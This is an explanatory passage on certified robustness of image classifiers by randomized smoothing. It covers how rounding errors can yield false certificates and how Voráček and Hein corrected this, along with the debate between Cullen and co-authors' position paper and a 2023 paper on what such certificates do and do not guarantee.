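The effect is stronger for images because a classifier can combine the traces from thousands of pixel values. The proof of the radius relies on the overlap between noisy copies of two similar images, but rounded arithmetic can almost eliminate that overlap. Voráček and Hein constructed a two-class classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could use such a construction to obtain false certificates on a known test set, much as some car makers programmed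 their engines to detect emissions tests.

Voráček and Hein fix this by rounding the noisy image to whole brightness levels before passing it to the classifier. The program uses random integers to draw each noisy brightness level directly from its exact distribution, rather than adding noise and then rounding. The certificate then applies to the classifier with the rounding step included. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the certified accuracies differed from those of standard smoothing by at most 0.4 points. The time per image rose from 9.82 seconds to 9.87 when all the images shared one batch of noise, and to 31.7 seconds when each image had its own. They found no substantial errors in the standard certificates of the ordinary networks they tested, but only the corrected procedure rules such errors out.

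### What a true certificate leaves open

A certificate can be valid even when the predicted label is wrong. *Position*, by Andrew Cullen and three co-authors, gives the example of a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every input. It would certify every image at a radius of $0.67\sigma$ but would be useless. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions, but computing it requires the true labels, which researchers have for test images but not for the images that a deployed system receives.

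For the same reason, a certificate does not show whether anyone has attacked the input, as *Position* concludes. An attacker may already have altered a photograph of a cat so that it lies deep in the region that the smoothed classifier labels "dog", and CERTIFY can then certify "dog".

A certificate is still informative if we know how much the attacker can change an image. Suppose an image arrives with the label "dog" and a certified radius of 0.8, and the attacker can change images by at most 0.5. The original image lies inside the certified ball, so the smoothed classifier would have labelled it "dog" too. If the label is wrong, the attack did not cause the error. This argument requires a known limit on the attack.

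The guarantee also depends on how one measures the change. If all $d$ pixel values of an image change by the same amount, a Euclidean radius $R$ covers the change only if that amount is smaller than $R/\sqrt d$. For a standard ImageNet input, $d$ is 150,528, so a radius of 0.5 allows a change of about a third of one brightness level per value. Many imperceptible changes therefore lie outside the certificate. Slightly shifting or rotating an image can also produce a large Euclidean distance, even though a person can still easily recognize the content. Smoothing can certify some such changes with a suitable form of noise. Fischer and colleagues used random rotations to certify the labels of three-dimensional objects under rotation, with 69% accuracy.

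*Position* argues that calling these results guarantees may lead users to neglect other protections, which could result in "security theater". Publishing the radii can also help attackers by showing them where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and his co-authors recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also want researchers to report computing requirements in a comparable form, test on more varied data and develop secure shared software. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but think users are likely to overestimate their protection.

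An earlier paper, *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), defends certificates based on Euclidean and similar distances. It describes resistance to small changes under these distances as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses, and argues that certification ends the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. It also doubts that robustness must reduce accuracy. The two papers disagree more about how to use the mathematics than about the mathematics itself. Checking a minimum requirement can be worthwhile even if meeting it does not make a system secure, but the case for publishing certificates is weaker if users mistake the minimum for full protection.
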